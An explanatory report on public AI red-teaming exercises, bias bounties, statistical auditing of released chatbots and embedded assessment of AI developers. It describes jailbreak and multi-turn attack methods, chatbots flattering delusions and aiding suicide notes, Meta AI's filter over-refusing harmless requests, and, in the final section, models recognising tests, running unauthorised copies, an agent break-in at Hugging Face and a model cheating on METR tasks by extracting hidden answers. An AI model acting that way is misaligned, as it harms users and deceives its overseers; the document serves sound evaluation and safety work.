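Crowds seem to find shallower flaws than expert teams, though it is not clear why. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON. Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on attacks that were easy to carry out. Expert teams had more time, and two of the companies described six or seven months of testing before release. The crowds may therefore have lacked expertise, time or both. An exercise that gave a crowd open instructions and generous resources would help to separate the two explanations, but none of the six did this.

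As a compromise, the organisers of the ARIA pilot and CAMLIS let almost anyone enter the first round, then chose the second team from the best scorers. This gives people without credentials a chance to take part. It also favours whatever skill the first round rewarded, and people who are good at extracting film spoilers may not be as good at testing office software.

An open event attracts people who hear about it and have the time, so its participants are not a representative sample of the population. One student at DEF CON 2023 said that many people in the Black community had not heard of the event. Organisers who want particular groups have to recruit them, as the AI Democracy Projects did in January 2024. That exercise brought together state and local election officials, journalists and researchers to rate five models' answers to election questions for bias, accuracy, completeness and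 harmfulness.

How testers are paid also affects how they work. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a model, and some took shortcuts to finish more tasks. One trick was to name a group and a letter, ask for an insulting term for that group starting with that letter, then repeat the request with new groups and letters. Prizes do not reward such volume unless the organisers pay for every success, but they leave most entrants unpaid.

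### Getting access to a model

An organiser can test a public product without its owner's agreement or ask the owner to take part. Owners can offer an unreleased version, or one with its safeguards removed, and they can explain how the system works. In return they may want confidentiality or a say over the results. At CAMLIS, owners applied to have their products tested and the organisers chose among them. Companies that volunteer may be more confident in their products than those that stay away, so the results of such an event are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

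Most practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, when the developer could still hold the product back. Community events are easier to arrange after release, when people can report how they use the product but have little say in whether it should exist.

Organisers also need to know exactly what they are testing. At DEF CON 2024, OLMo ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer outright. OLMo sometimes failed to follow that instruction. The organisers discovered this more permissive setting while processing reports, and participants never saw it. Many of the flaws participants reported reflected how the model and filter worked together, not the model alone.

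Practical arrangements take longer than one might expect. The organisers of that event had three months and combined four existing pieces of software. The most useful feature was a log of every prompt and answer, which stopped participants from submitting only the cases that supported their argument. The most serious omission was a way to label answers as safe or unsafe, so participants had to explain their judgements in a free-text box.

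### Writing the tasks

Fixed tasks make it easier to cover known harms, compare models and score beginners' work. DEF CON 2023 used 21 set categories for these reasons. But a practitioner who favoured set categories told Singh and colleagues that testers tend to reproduce examples from the categories they are given, even when the organisers encourage them to look elsewhere.

Open tasks are meant to reveal harms that nobody has listed. They also avoid making people from one culture apply another's idea of what is offensive. But they don't guarantee variety. At DEF CON 2024, the choice of participants narrowed the search even though the organisers deliberately gave little direction. Most entrants tried to get past the safety filter, as hackers usually do, and few looked for harmless answers that contradicted the documentation.

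A broad task with one unusual constraint can work better than a completely open or very narrow one. Adversarial Nibbler, an online contest that began in July 2023, set only four broad categories of harm but asked for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Requiring innocent-looking prompts directed attention to failures that ordinary users could meet by accident. Jailbreak contests tend to miss these failures, and one practitioner said that nobody knows how to red-team for normal users.

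Tasks also need local detail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that standard lists of AI harms are too general to use without adapting them to local norms. The Singapore challenge was an attempt to adapt them across Asia and the Pacific. Translating an English list would not be enough, because it may have no equivalent for a stereotype about a caste, region or dialect.

### Briefing and protecting participants

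Participants need to know what a good submission looks like before they begin. At DEF CON 2024 many did not, and the judges ended up running a help desk. McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template and a public display of accepted reports, which would also reduce duplicates. Beginners may need more help. A participant in Greenwood compared the event to giving caviar to a baby and said the level in the room was "zero to level one".

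Majumdar and colleagues note that seeing harmful content and trying to think like an attacker can harm testers psychologically. Organisers can reduce the risk by warning people about the material, letting them choose another task and giving them someone to talk to. They need to take particular care when an exercise on hate speech includes people the speech attacks, because they are asking these people to read abuse of themselves for the benefit of others.

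Participants should consent to the collection and use of their data, as well as to the content they may encounter. The DEF CON 2023 exercise produced an open dataset of conversations, and people often put personal details into prompts. Participants should hear beforehand what the organisers will record, who will receive it and whether anyone may use it to train a model.

Confidentiality agreements can discourage testers from reporting flaws. Some contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they had kept a safety problem from the company that hired them because they feared that reporting it under the contract would stop them from writing about it. Participants would have less reason to withhold problems if the agreement let them publish after a fixed delay.

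Organisers also need to protect bystanders. Singh and colleagues describe how a television station in St Louis, Missouri, caused a lockdown and panic when it tested security at local schools without adequate precautions. Organisers of AI exercises can avoid similar harm by having participants attack a test copy of the system rather than the one real customers use.

### Judging submissions: the DEF CON 2024 method

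Judges need a standard for what counts as a flaw, and at DEF CON 2024 they used the developer's own documentation. The reasoning was that nobody can show a system has failed until its developer says what it is meant to do. Before the event, OLMo's developers prepared a model card, a public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made its claims unachievable, stating that OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would prevent harmful ones. Any unexpected behaviour outside that stated purpose and scope counted as a flaw.

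A report went through these steps:

1. The participant chose a claim in the model card and looked for behaviour that contradicted it.
2. The participant submitted the prompts and answers with a written argument.
3. A panel, drawn mainly from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, asked whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.
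4. The panel rejected the report, sent it back for more work or accepted it. Acceptance brought a bounty and gave grounds for changing the documentation.

The panel gave a report a full review only if it passed some quick checks. It returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the participant had found a single prompt that defeated the filter, which confirmed a known weakness but did not show a pattern. Any system whose answers vary will fail occasionally, so the panel wanted evidence that the failures were systematic.

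This frustrated people used to computer security, where one working attack is normally enough. During the first day the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. At the end of that day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks and required more general evidence.

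One security engineer was frustrated when the panel initially rejected his single prompts. He then received some $50 bounties, but was frustrated again when single jailbreaks stopped qualifying. He kept going, talked repeatedly with the judges, and won two $500 bounties, a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work and $350 in other payments. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend keeping small rewards but limiting them. That seems sensible, although one participant's experience is weak evidence for any particular bounty amount.

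The method has two weaknesses. First, the documentation can't always settle what counts as harmful, so judges still have to decide. The panel found that the same answer might be dangerous or useful depending on why the user wanted it, and that a religious image might be taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Second, although OLMo's developers made ambitious claims for people to attack, a commercial developer could reduce the number of reportable flaws by promising less, without making its product safer. Outside organisers can avoid this problem by adding standards of their own, such as anti-discrimination law or a professional code.

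### Publishing, and the missing CAMLIS report

Organisers can publish everything, publish after a delay, publish only what the developer approves, or keep the results private. The usual reason for withholding details is that attackers could use them. This justifies withholding a working attack on a live product, but not most other information about an exercise. Feffer and colleagues found that only three of their six cases had published examples of harmful output, and none gave the full cost. They ask organisers to name at least the important risks that nobody tested. Publishing costs would help other non-profits decide whether they could afford a similar exercise.

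The CAMLIS exercise shows how a sponsor can keep results from the public. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024 and found 139 new ways round their safeguards. The official report never appeared, reportedly for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), appears to describe the same exercise. The participant writes that the testers' report on the vulnerabilities and their attacks was never published, and points to the date, January 2025, when the US administration changed, leaving readers to infer why.

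The organisers' 2025 paper describes an exercise with two teams, six categories of risk and four owners, whose products included text-to-video generation and tools for answering questions from documents. Testers were supposed to judge whether NIST's list of generative-AI risks, known as AI 600-1, was useful for this work. The paper does not list the flaws, name the owners or give the testers' verdict on NIST's list. It describes the government partner as "undisclosed", but The Decoder identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

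The political explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is only press reports and the timing. The loss to others is clearer. Companies that used similar products could not check for the same weaknesses, and outsiders could not tell how serious the 139 findings were or how many were variations on a few tricks. A non-profit working with a government or company should therefore get written agreement on a publication date and on its right to publish a safe version if the partner does not publish.

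### Returning the results

Developers need more than a list of successful attacks. A practitioner who had worked on red-teaming inside a company told Singh and colleagues that staff there would not change a policy because of one example. They would look for similar cases, work out whether these formed a pattern and measure how often it occurred before choosing a remedy. Organisers can speed this up by grouping related findings and including the prompts, the settings and the reason each answer is harmful.

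The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. One model developer explained that people who know how to reduce harm often work far from the product, while those who control how customers use it lack that knowledge. Retraining a large model is expensive, so the fix is more likely to be an extra round of training, a new filter or a change to the surrounding software. The company that deploys the model may control the filter, in which case it should get the report too.

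Majumdar and colleagues say developers should track each issue, rank it by risk, make a change and check that the change has not caused a new problem. They don't expect developers to fix everything, but argue that testing without this process is performative. Participants can help by rerunning their original attacks and trying new ones, since a filter that blocks the exact wording of a published prompt may miss a paraphrase.

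Developers often don't tell participants what happened to their findings. An academic who tested a model for a company heard that it might use his prompts to update its safety filters and might revise its content policy, but he never learned whether it did either. Organisers can ask the developer for a short written response to each group of findings and send it to all participants, including those whose reports failed.

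### Bias bounties

A bias bounty applies the bug-bounty model to discrimination and other behavioural flaws. It can run online for weeks, which suits people who can't travel to a conference and problems that take time to demonstrate. Judging is harder than in a security bounty, because entrants may disagree with the judges about what is unfair. The organiser also has to set payouts carefully, as the rush for $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON showed.

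Twitter ran and paid for an early bounty programme in 2021, and presented it at DEF CON's AI Village. Humane Intelligence used the dataset from the public exercise at DEF CON 2023 to create its own bounty programme in 2024. Two separate bodies now use the name Humane Intelligence, so people entering a contest under that name should check which body is running it, who will pay the prizes and who will own the entries.

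### Protected, or used?

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in public red-teaming is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Their interviewees gave conflicting answers. An expert on AI risk who had helped to organise an event said that members of the public do not care about the details of AI design and "just want to be protected". A community-college student who attended DEF CON 2023 valued the chance to influence how companies develop AI, but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing generous. Another student was glad to learn from the people there and wanted more of the Black community to have the same opportunity.

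Those answers reflect different ideas of what participation is for. On the instrumental view, people's prompts and judgements are information for improving a system, and an event succeeds if the system gets better. On the deliberative view, people take part because they have a right to discuss how AI affects them and to question those who control it, so an event could succeed without finding any new flaws. Adversarial Nibbler was mainly instrumental and Greenwood mainly deliberative, while DEF CON 2023 tried to be both.

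Disagreement about how much to rely on experts is older than AI. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life was too complicated for citizens to have an informed opinion on every public question, and that experts should do more of the governing. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts cannot know what people need unless people can tell them. Public red-teaming gives some support to both views. Untrained participants at DEF CON struggled to produce useful technical evidence, but experts would probably not have known to ask about a particular town in India.

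An organiser can pursue both aims if it says so at the start. Otherwise it can too easily recruit people by promising safer AI and then, when no developer acts, call the event a success in public education. The deliberative aim also requires more than inviting people to write prompts. Singh and colleagues object that the public usually tests finished systems and has no part in deciding what companies should build. Paying participants and giving them a vote on the question would help, though neither would give them power over the developer.

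The study's 26 interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is. The researchers found interviewees through recommendations and their own networks, and most of the interviewees were practitioners, not ordinary participants. Nearly all the interviews took place in 2023.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies or officials offer it as an answer to every possible risk. Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Practitioners don't agree on what the term "red-teaming" covers, who should do the testing or what they should report. In the six cases the paper examines, red-teaming always found harmful behaviour, yet no developer decided against releasing its model. Developers described various remedies, but often in too little detail for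 outsiders to judge whether they worked.

This evidence is limited because the cases come from public documents, and companies may have done more in private. A developer could also take the findings seriously and still release the system, if it fixed the worst problems first. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that, in every case, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object more to the claims people make for red-teaming than to the practice itself.

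Organisers of public exercises largely accept that point. Humane Intelligence's researchers said after DEF CON 2023 that public red-teaming was no substitute for other measures, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) notes that the event covered only text, not images, audio or video. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* agrees that red-teaming is "not a silver bullet", but argues that public exercises correct two faults of in-house testing by bringing in a wider range of testers and replacing general lists of harms with ones that fit local conditions. They can also help small companies that could not afford to do their own testing.

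A diverse team is a reasonable answer to the complaint about who does the testing, but a weaker one to the question of what happens afterwards. Even if the team finds 139 ways round a set of safeguards, the public may be no safer if nobody publishes the findings or can tell whether the owners fixed the flaws.

Whether a particular exercise was theatre is a factual question, and outsiders can look for several kinds of evidence:

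- a statement from before the test of what result would make the developer delay, restrict or change the product;
- a named person or team responsible for the response;
- a second test showing that the attacks, and new variations on them, succeed less often, without the system refusing more harmless requests;
- a published account of the risks that nobody tested.

One practitioner compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, in which a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one proves little. A company that cites a public exercise as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than the exercise can show, even if the organisers ran it well.

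On this evidence, the DEF CON 2024 exercise did fairly well. It had a written standard and public results, and it led to documentation changes that anyone could check. It did not show that people who used OLMo afterwards came to less harm. Outsiders cannot assess the CAMLIS exercise without either the report or an account from the four owners of what they changed.

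## Testing a released product and showing that the result holds

A developer, like the judges at DEF CON 2024, will want more than one bad answer before accepting that a product has a systematic flaw. A group that wants a released product changed therefore needs to measure how often the product fails, using a test that others can repeat.

Such a test can be cheap. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) spent about $42 on paid access to models when they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for *Online Harms AI Audit*, not counting staff time or the university hardware they used. It is harder to design a test that stands up to the developer's objections.

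The steps are easier to follow in an invented case. A county benefits office in the United States has put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about food, housing and childcare benefits. A software vendor built the chatbot on a general-purpose model that it rents from a larger AI company. Caseworkers at a local advice charity keep meeting Spanish speakers who qualify for help but never applied, because the chatbot told them they were ineligible. The charity can use the chatbot only through the free account that any resident can open.

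### From a complaint to a question

The charity first writes down that it wants to measure how often the chatbot tells people who qualify for a benefit that they do not, and whether it does so more often in Spanish than in English. It calls such an answer a wrong refusal. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to say what they have left out. The network consists of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, not complaints about finished products, but this advice applies equally to both.

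It also helps to know who will use the answer. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute recommends first identifying the decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light testing. Here the county must decide whether to keep the Spanish service running. The charity tries a dozen conversations to see whether there is anything to study. It leaves them out of the final count because it has already seen their results.

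### Writing realistic scenarios

Clients and caseworkers write 60 situations based on real cases, with the personal details changed. Everyone described in them qualifies for a benefit, and a benefits lawyer confirms this before the test. Fluent speakers write each situation in both languages with the same facts. They keep the spelling mistakes, regional words and English programme names that clients use, which translation software would remove. The charity also writes some situations about people who do not qualify, because a chatbot that approved everyone would never wrongly refuse anyone.

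Other groups have had to simulate users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help plan violence, using scenarios modelled on real attacks and adding clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks, according to ASIS International. Researchers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and technology, spent four months testing chatbots as sources of emotional support for teenagers, according to Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. In one conversation, described in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, a simulated user told Gemini that she had built a crystal ball and that only she received its messages. Gemini called this a "unique and profound ability". Isolated questions would be unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, because the warning signs build up over several messages.

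Transluce went furthest in making its simulated users realistic. In August 2026 it published a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce made the simulated users more like real ones by using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their users' chats and shared without the conversations themselves. Transluce measured 14 behaviours in dozens of models and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent.

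OpenAI said the study showed "encouraging progress", Google said Gemini was improving, and Anthropic said such reports showed where its safeguards needed work. In the statements Axios quotes, none of the companies disputes the method. Calling the users unrealistic would have been awkward for companies that had helped make them realistic. However, Transluce had to rely on those companies for the patterns, which most small groups could not get at all. The best substitute is to involve affected people, and for a local benefits service this may be better than using a developer's data.

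### Accounts and records

Chatbots can remember earlier conversations, so a tester who has already asked several questions may get a different answer than a new user would. To prevent this, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, created new accounts with identical settings, switched off memory and opened a fresh browser for every question. Steel and colleagues could not disable memory on some products, and creating a new account for every conversation was impractical. They searched their transcripts for references to earlier chats and found none, although memory could have affected the answers without being mentioned in them.

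The charity uses several new accounts and alternates between Spanish and English, so that an update halfway through affects both languages. For every conversation it records:

- the date, time and account;
- the name and version of the product and model, if the page shows them;
- the language, device, location and settings;
- the whole conversation, as text and as a screen recording;
- any run it discarded, and why.

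Reporting discarded runs matters because a tester could otherwise drop inconvenient results unnoticed. Steel and colleagues report that about 58% of their attempted runs were valid. They discarded the rest because their own attacking software had written in the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test.

### Scoring the answers

The charity sets its scoring rule before the first conversation. A conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot tells an eligible person that they do not qualify or should not apply. It still counts as a failure if the chatbot adds "contact the office to confirm", because many people would stop reading before that line. If the chatbot avoids the question, scorers put the conversation in a separate category.

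Warnings need the same care in tests of more dangerous advice. Transluce found that newer models increasingly put helpful and harmful material in the same response, for instance by urging a user to seek support while also writing a farewell note for them. Scorers should therefore mark the warning and the harmful content separately. If they give one overall mark, a harmful response may score well because it includes a hotline number.

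Two bilingual caseworkers score all 120 conversations without seeing each other's marks. Suppose each marks 24 as failures, and they agree on 21 failures and 93 acceptable answers. They agree 95% of the time, which sounds excellent, but most answers are acceptable, so two people marking at random in those proportions would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.84

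A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two scorers discuss the six disputed conversations, and a third person decides any they cannot settle. The charity publishes the kappa calculated before this discussion.

Agreement between scorers depends heavily on what they have to judge. In Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, scorers looked for five fairly concrete behaviours, such as whether a chatbot offered a crisis hotline, and their agreement reached 0.775 on a related measure for several scorers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) asked research assistants to grade the strength of eight behaviours, including sycophancy and escalation, and the correlation between the two graders was only 0.41. The paper suggests more training and fewer, more distinct categories. Its main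 findings held whichever grader's marks the researchers used, a useful check when agreement is poor.

Large tests often use another AI model to score the answers. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 answers by hand and agreed with their software on 98.7% of them. For a test of 120 conversations, having two people do the scoring is simpler and more convincing.

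### Choosing a baseline

A failure rate is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If the chatbot refuses 30% of eligible Spanish speakers, the reason might be the language or the complexity of benefits law. Comparing this rate with the rate for English conversations that contain the same facts helps to separate these explanations. To judge whether the chatbot is worth having, the charity would need another baseline, such as the error rate of the county's telephone advisers.

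Testers can also use competing products as a baseline. Steel and colleagues used software to press several systems with the same kinds of harmful request for up to 20 turns. It succeeded in 62% of runs against the Gemini model and 2% against Anthropic's Haiku. With a gap that large, the weaker system's developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could do better.

A product can have a low failure rate because it refuses too much. Meta AI's app gave harmful content in only 5% of runs, but its filter blocked 87% of runs, mostly in response to harmless opening questions. A fair comparison therefore includes ordinary requests that the product should answer.

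### How sure can the charity be?

The chatbot gives wrong refusals in 18 of the 60 Spanish conversations and 6 of the 60 English ones.

| Measurement | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18 of 60 | 30% | about 20 to 43% |
| English | 6 of 60 | 10% | about 5 to 20% |
| Gap | | 20 percentage points | about 6 to 34 points |

The interval shows how far the estimate might be out because the charity ran 60 conversations and not thousands. If many groups repeated the test and calculated intervals in this way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a single rate, the Wilson formula works well even with small samples:

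(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 60, the interval is 20% to 43%.

The two intervals meet at about 20%, which might suggest that the languages barely differ. The way to find out is to calculate an interval for the gap itself:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

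= 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.0035 + 0.0015) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.14

This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. The size of the gap is much less certain. The charity can say that the chatbot fails more often in Spanish, but it should not tell a newspaper that the chatbot is "three times worse" without giving the range.

This formula treats the Spanish and English conversations as unrelated, although they share the same 60 situations. If the situations that fail in English also tend to fail in Spanish, a calculation using the matched pairs would give a narrower interval, so 6 to 34 points is a cautious estimate. Neither calculation corrects for badly chosen situations. If caseworkers remembered only their strangest cases, the measured failure rates might not apply to ordinary ones.

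### Why 1,200 answers can be worth about 60

It is tempting to enlarge a sample by asking the same question many times. But answers to one prompt tend to resemble one another, so each repeat adds less information than a new prompt would. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. Suppose the charity had written only 12 situations and run each five times in each language. With ρ at 0.5, the 60 conversations per language would have given only as much information as 20 independent ones. The interval for the gap would then have run from about −4 to 44 points, and the charity could not have ruled out that the answers were equally good in both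 languages.

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is the best-known recent test of chatbots and teenagers. Researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts, posing as 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, extreme dieting or drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each account and recorded the conversations. They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) to be harmful. A second researcher checked the marks, and a third helped to settle disagreements. This catches mistakes, but it is weaker than having two people score the answers independently, because people tend to go along with a mark they have already seen.

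If all 1,200 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 50 to 56%. The report's appendix shows that they were not. Through the API, 24 of the 60 prompts produced no harmful answers in 20 attempts each. The other 36 produced all 638 harmful answers, which made up 89% of the answers to those prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt, ρ, must therefore be at least about 0.75, which makes the 1,200 answers equivalent to 60 to 80 independent ones. A fairer interval is roughly 40 to 65%.

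The central finding holds after this correction, because even 40% would be alarming. But 53% is not the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong, because the researchers chose the prompts, which range from requests for methods of self-harm to a question about whether skin-picking delays healing. Only one prompt mentions a 13-year-old, and API requests don't come from an account with a registered age. The recorded conversations are better evidence of how ChatGPT treated users who had registered as children. According to PBS, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them and found that the chatbot typically gave warnings and then provided detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI replied that it was still working on the chatbot's responses.

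Repeating a test is useful for showing whether a particular failure is reproducible, which a developer needs to know before trying to fix it. Steel and colleagues attacked each target up to three times, and in 27% of their test combinations one attempt succeeded while another failed. Part of that variation came from the attacking software, which wrote new messages each time. Still, a company that tries a reported prompt once and gets a safe answer has not shown that the report was wrong. When analysing repeated runs, testers should treat the question, not the individual answer, as the unit of sampling, as Wang and colleagues did when they calculated how consistent the answers were.

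### The app, the API and silent updates

Testing through an API is quick, cheap and easy to automate, but most people use the app, which may add hidden instructions, filters and memory, or use a different model. Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the app. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They tried to reproduce the app by adding published copies of its hidden instructions and changing the API's settings, but this did not reliably remove the difference.

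The gap between the API and the app can be much larger for harmful behaviour, and its direction is hard to predict. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second AI model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. The app also looked worse in *Fake Friend*, where it gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, compared with 36 through the API. However, the researchers could press the app with follow-up messages.

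A tester may not even know which model the app is using. Attacks by Steel and colleagues succeeded in 62% of runs on ChatGPT's API and 38% on its app. But the free app mostly used a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, and occasionally a stronger one, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the app's safeguards.

Updates cause similar trouble over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an earlier benchmark run on the same starting prompts in August. Harmful behaviour had been about ten times as common as protective behaviour, and two months later the ratio had roughly reversed. Steel and colleagues happened to be testing Gemini when Google released a new version. The overall success rate of their attacks hardly changed, moving from 58% to 62%, but this concealed large shifts:

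- attacks seeking self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 runs on the old version and 4 of 12 on the new one;
- attacks seeking bullying messages aimed at a child went from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6;
- the success rate in English rose from 57% to 77%, while in French it fell from 60% to 47%.

The samples for individual harms are tiny, but the language result still matters to the charity's case because a gap between languages can appear or disappear with a single release. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI testing is limited to English, so a developer may not notice such a change. The charity tests the chatbot on the county's website, finishes within a week and puts the dates beside the results.

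### Selected results

If a report prints only five shocking answers, readers can't tell how many unremarkable ones the testers left out. The charity therefore publishes the full count, the scoring rule and all 120 conversations, with personal details removed. If it had to withhold some conversations, it could publish a random sample. It can still open its report with the most upsetting case, as long as readers can see how typical that case is.

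A group can also select results less visibly, by testing until the gap looks large and then stopping. It will then find large gaps too often, so the charity decided in advance to test 60 conversations per language. Someone who makes 20 unrelated comparisons at the usual 95% standard should expect about one false alarm. If the charity had tested ten languages and reported only the worst, it would have needed to say so and apply a stricter standard. Wang and colleagues made such a correction for the 63 comparisons in their study.

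### What developers say in reply

OpenAI raised two of the usual objections to a later test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The centre reported that 63 of 120 responses from GPT-5 were harmful, compared with 52 of 120 from the older GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI said the centre had used the API, which lacked some of the chatbot's protections, and that the results did not reflect improvements made in early October 2025. These included parental controls and automatic switching to safer models.

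The complaint about the API is valid if the tester makes claims about what children see in the app. Testers can answer it by repeating some of the prompts in the app. The complaint does not show that the app is safer, and the centre's earlier results for GPT-4o suggested the opposite. Other companies' products also use models through an API, so failures in the API may affect users whom the safeguards in the developer's own app do not protect.

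A developer can fairly object that test results may not describe a product it has since updated. But the update does not excuse what the product did before, and the developer should say what changed and when so that outsiders can run the same test again.

OpenAI could have made a better objection by disputing the claim that GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o. Imran Ahmed, the centre's chief executive, called GPT-5 an "upgrade" that generated "even more potential harm". Its rate of harmful answers was 9 percentage points higher, but the interval was roughly −3 to 22 even if all the responses were independent, so the data do not establish that it was worse. They do suggest that both models gave harmful answers to a large share of these prompts, which was reason enough for concern.

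Developers may also object that real people do not behave like the testers. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true of their study. Their software imitated a determined user who knew how to get round refusals, so their overall success rate of 35% does not describe what happens when someone asks a simple question. The county could hardly make this objection, because its own residents wrote the test situations. It might argue that the charity sees only people with difficult cases. The county could test that by drawing a random sample from the chatbot's logs, which the charity can't see.

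Another objection is that a search engine provides the same information. This is partly valid for general facts about drugs, and testers can check it by including a web search as a baseline. The objection is weaker for a personalised plan, and it doesn't apply to a wrong refusal, where the information is false.

### Testing the fix

Suppose the vendor says it has fixed the Spanish service. The charity writes 60 new situations of the same kind, in case the vendor corrected only the original ones, then tests the service on them and finds no wrong refusals.

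That is a large improvement on 18 in 60, but it does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 5%. If 10,000 eligible Spanish speakers used the chatbot in a year, as many as 500 might still receive a wrong refusal. To bring the limit down to 1%, the charity would need to test about 300 different situations without finding a failure.

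The charity also reruns the English test and the situations about people who do not qualify. If the vendor had only told the chatbot to be more encouraging, the wrong refusals would disappear, but the chatbot would start sending ineligible people to apply. The charity keeps some situations unpublished and retries them every few months, because a later update to the underlying model could bring the fault back without anyone at the county noticing.

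## Assessing an AI developer from inside

The advice charity could measure wrong refusals on its own, because any resident can open the county's chatbot, but it could not find out whether the vendor tested the Spanish service before launch or whether anyone reads the complaints. The problem is larger at the companies that build the underlying models. They use new models internally, often long before release, and outsiders can learn little from the public product about what those models do there or how well staff monitor them.

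In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work within the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal models, documents or staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas AI assessors are invited by the developer and negotiate their terms with it.

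### What a finished model leaves out

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model shortly before its release, using the final checkpoint (the version saved at the end of training). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. A model with aims of its own might run copies of itself without permission or try to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo says that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened much earlier in development.

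Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model that sometimes misbehaves is less dangerous if monitoring software covers everything it does and somebody acts on the alerts. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Assessors who can see training records and ordinary internal use can compare these with a clean test result.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published it. But METR reached a similar conclusion from a test it had just run. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, with access to the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model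 cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer, that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

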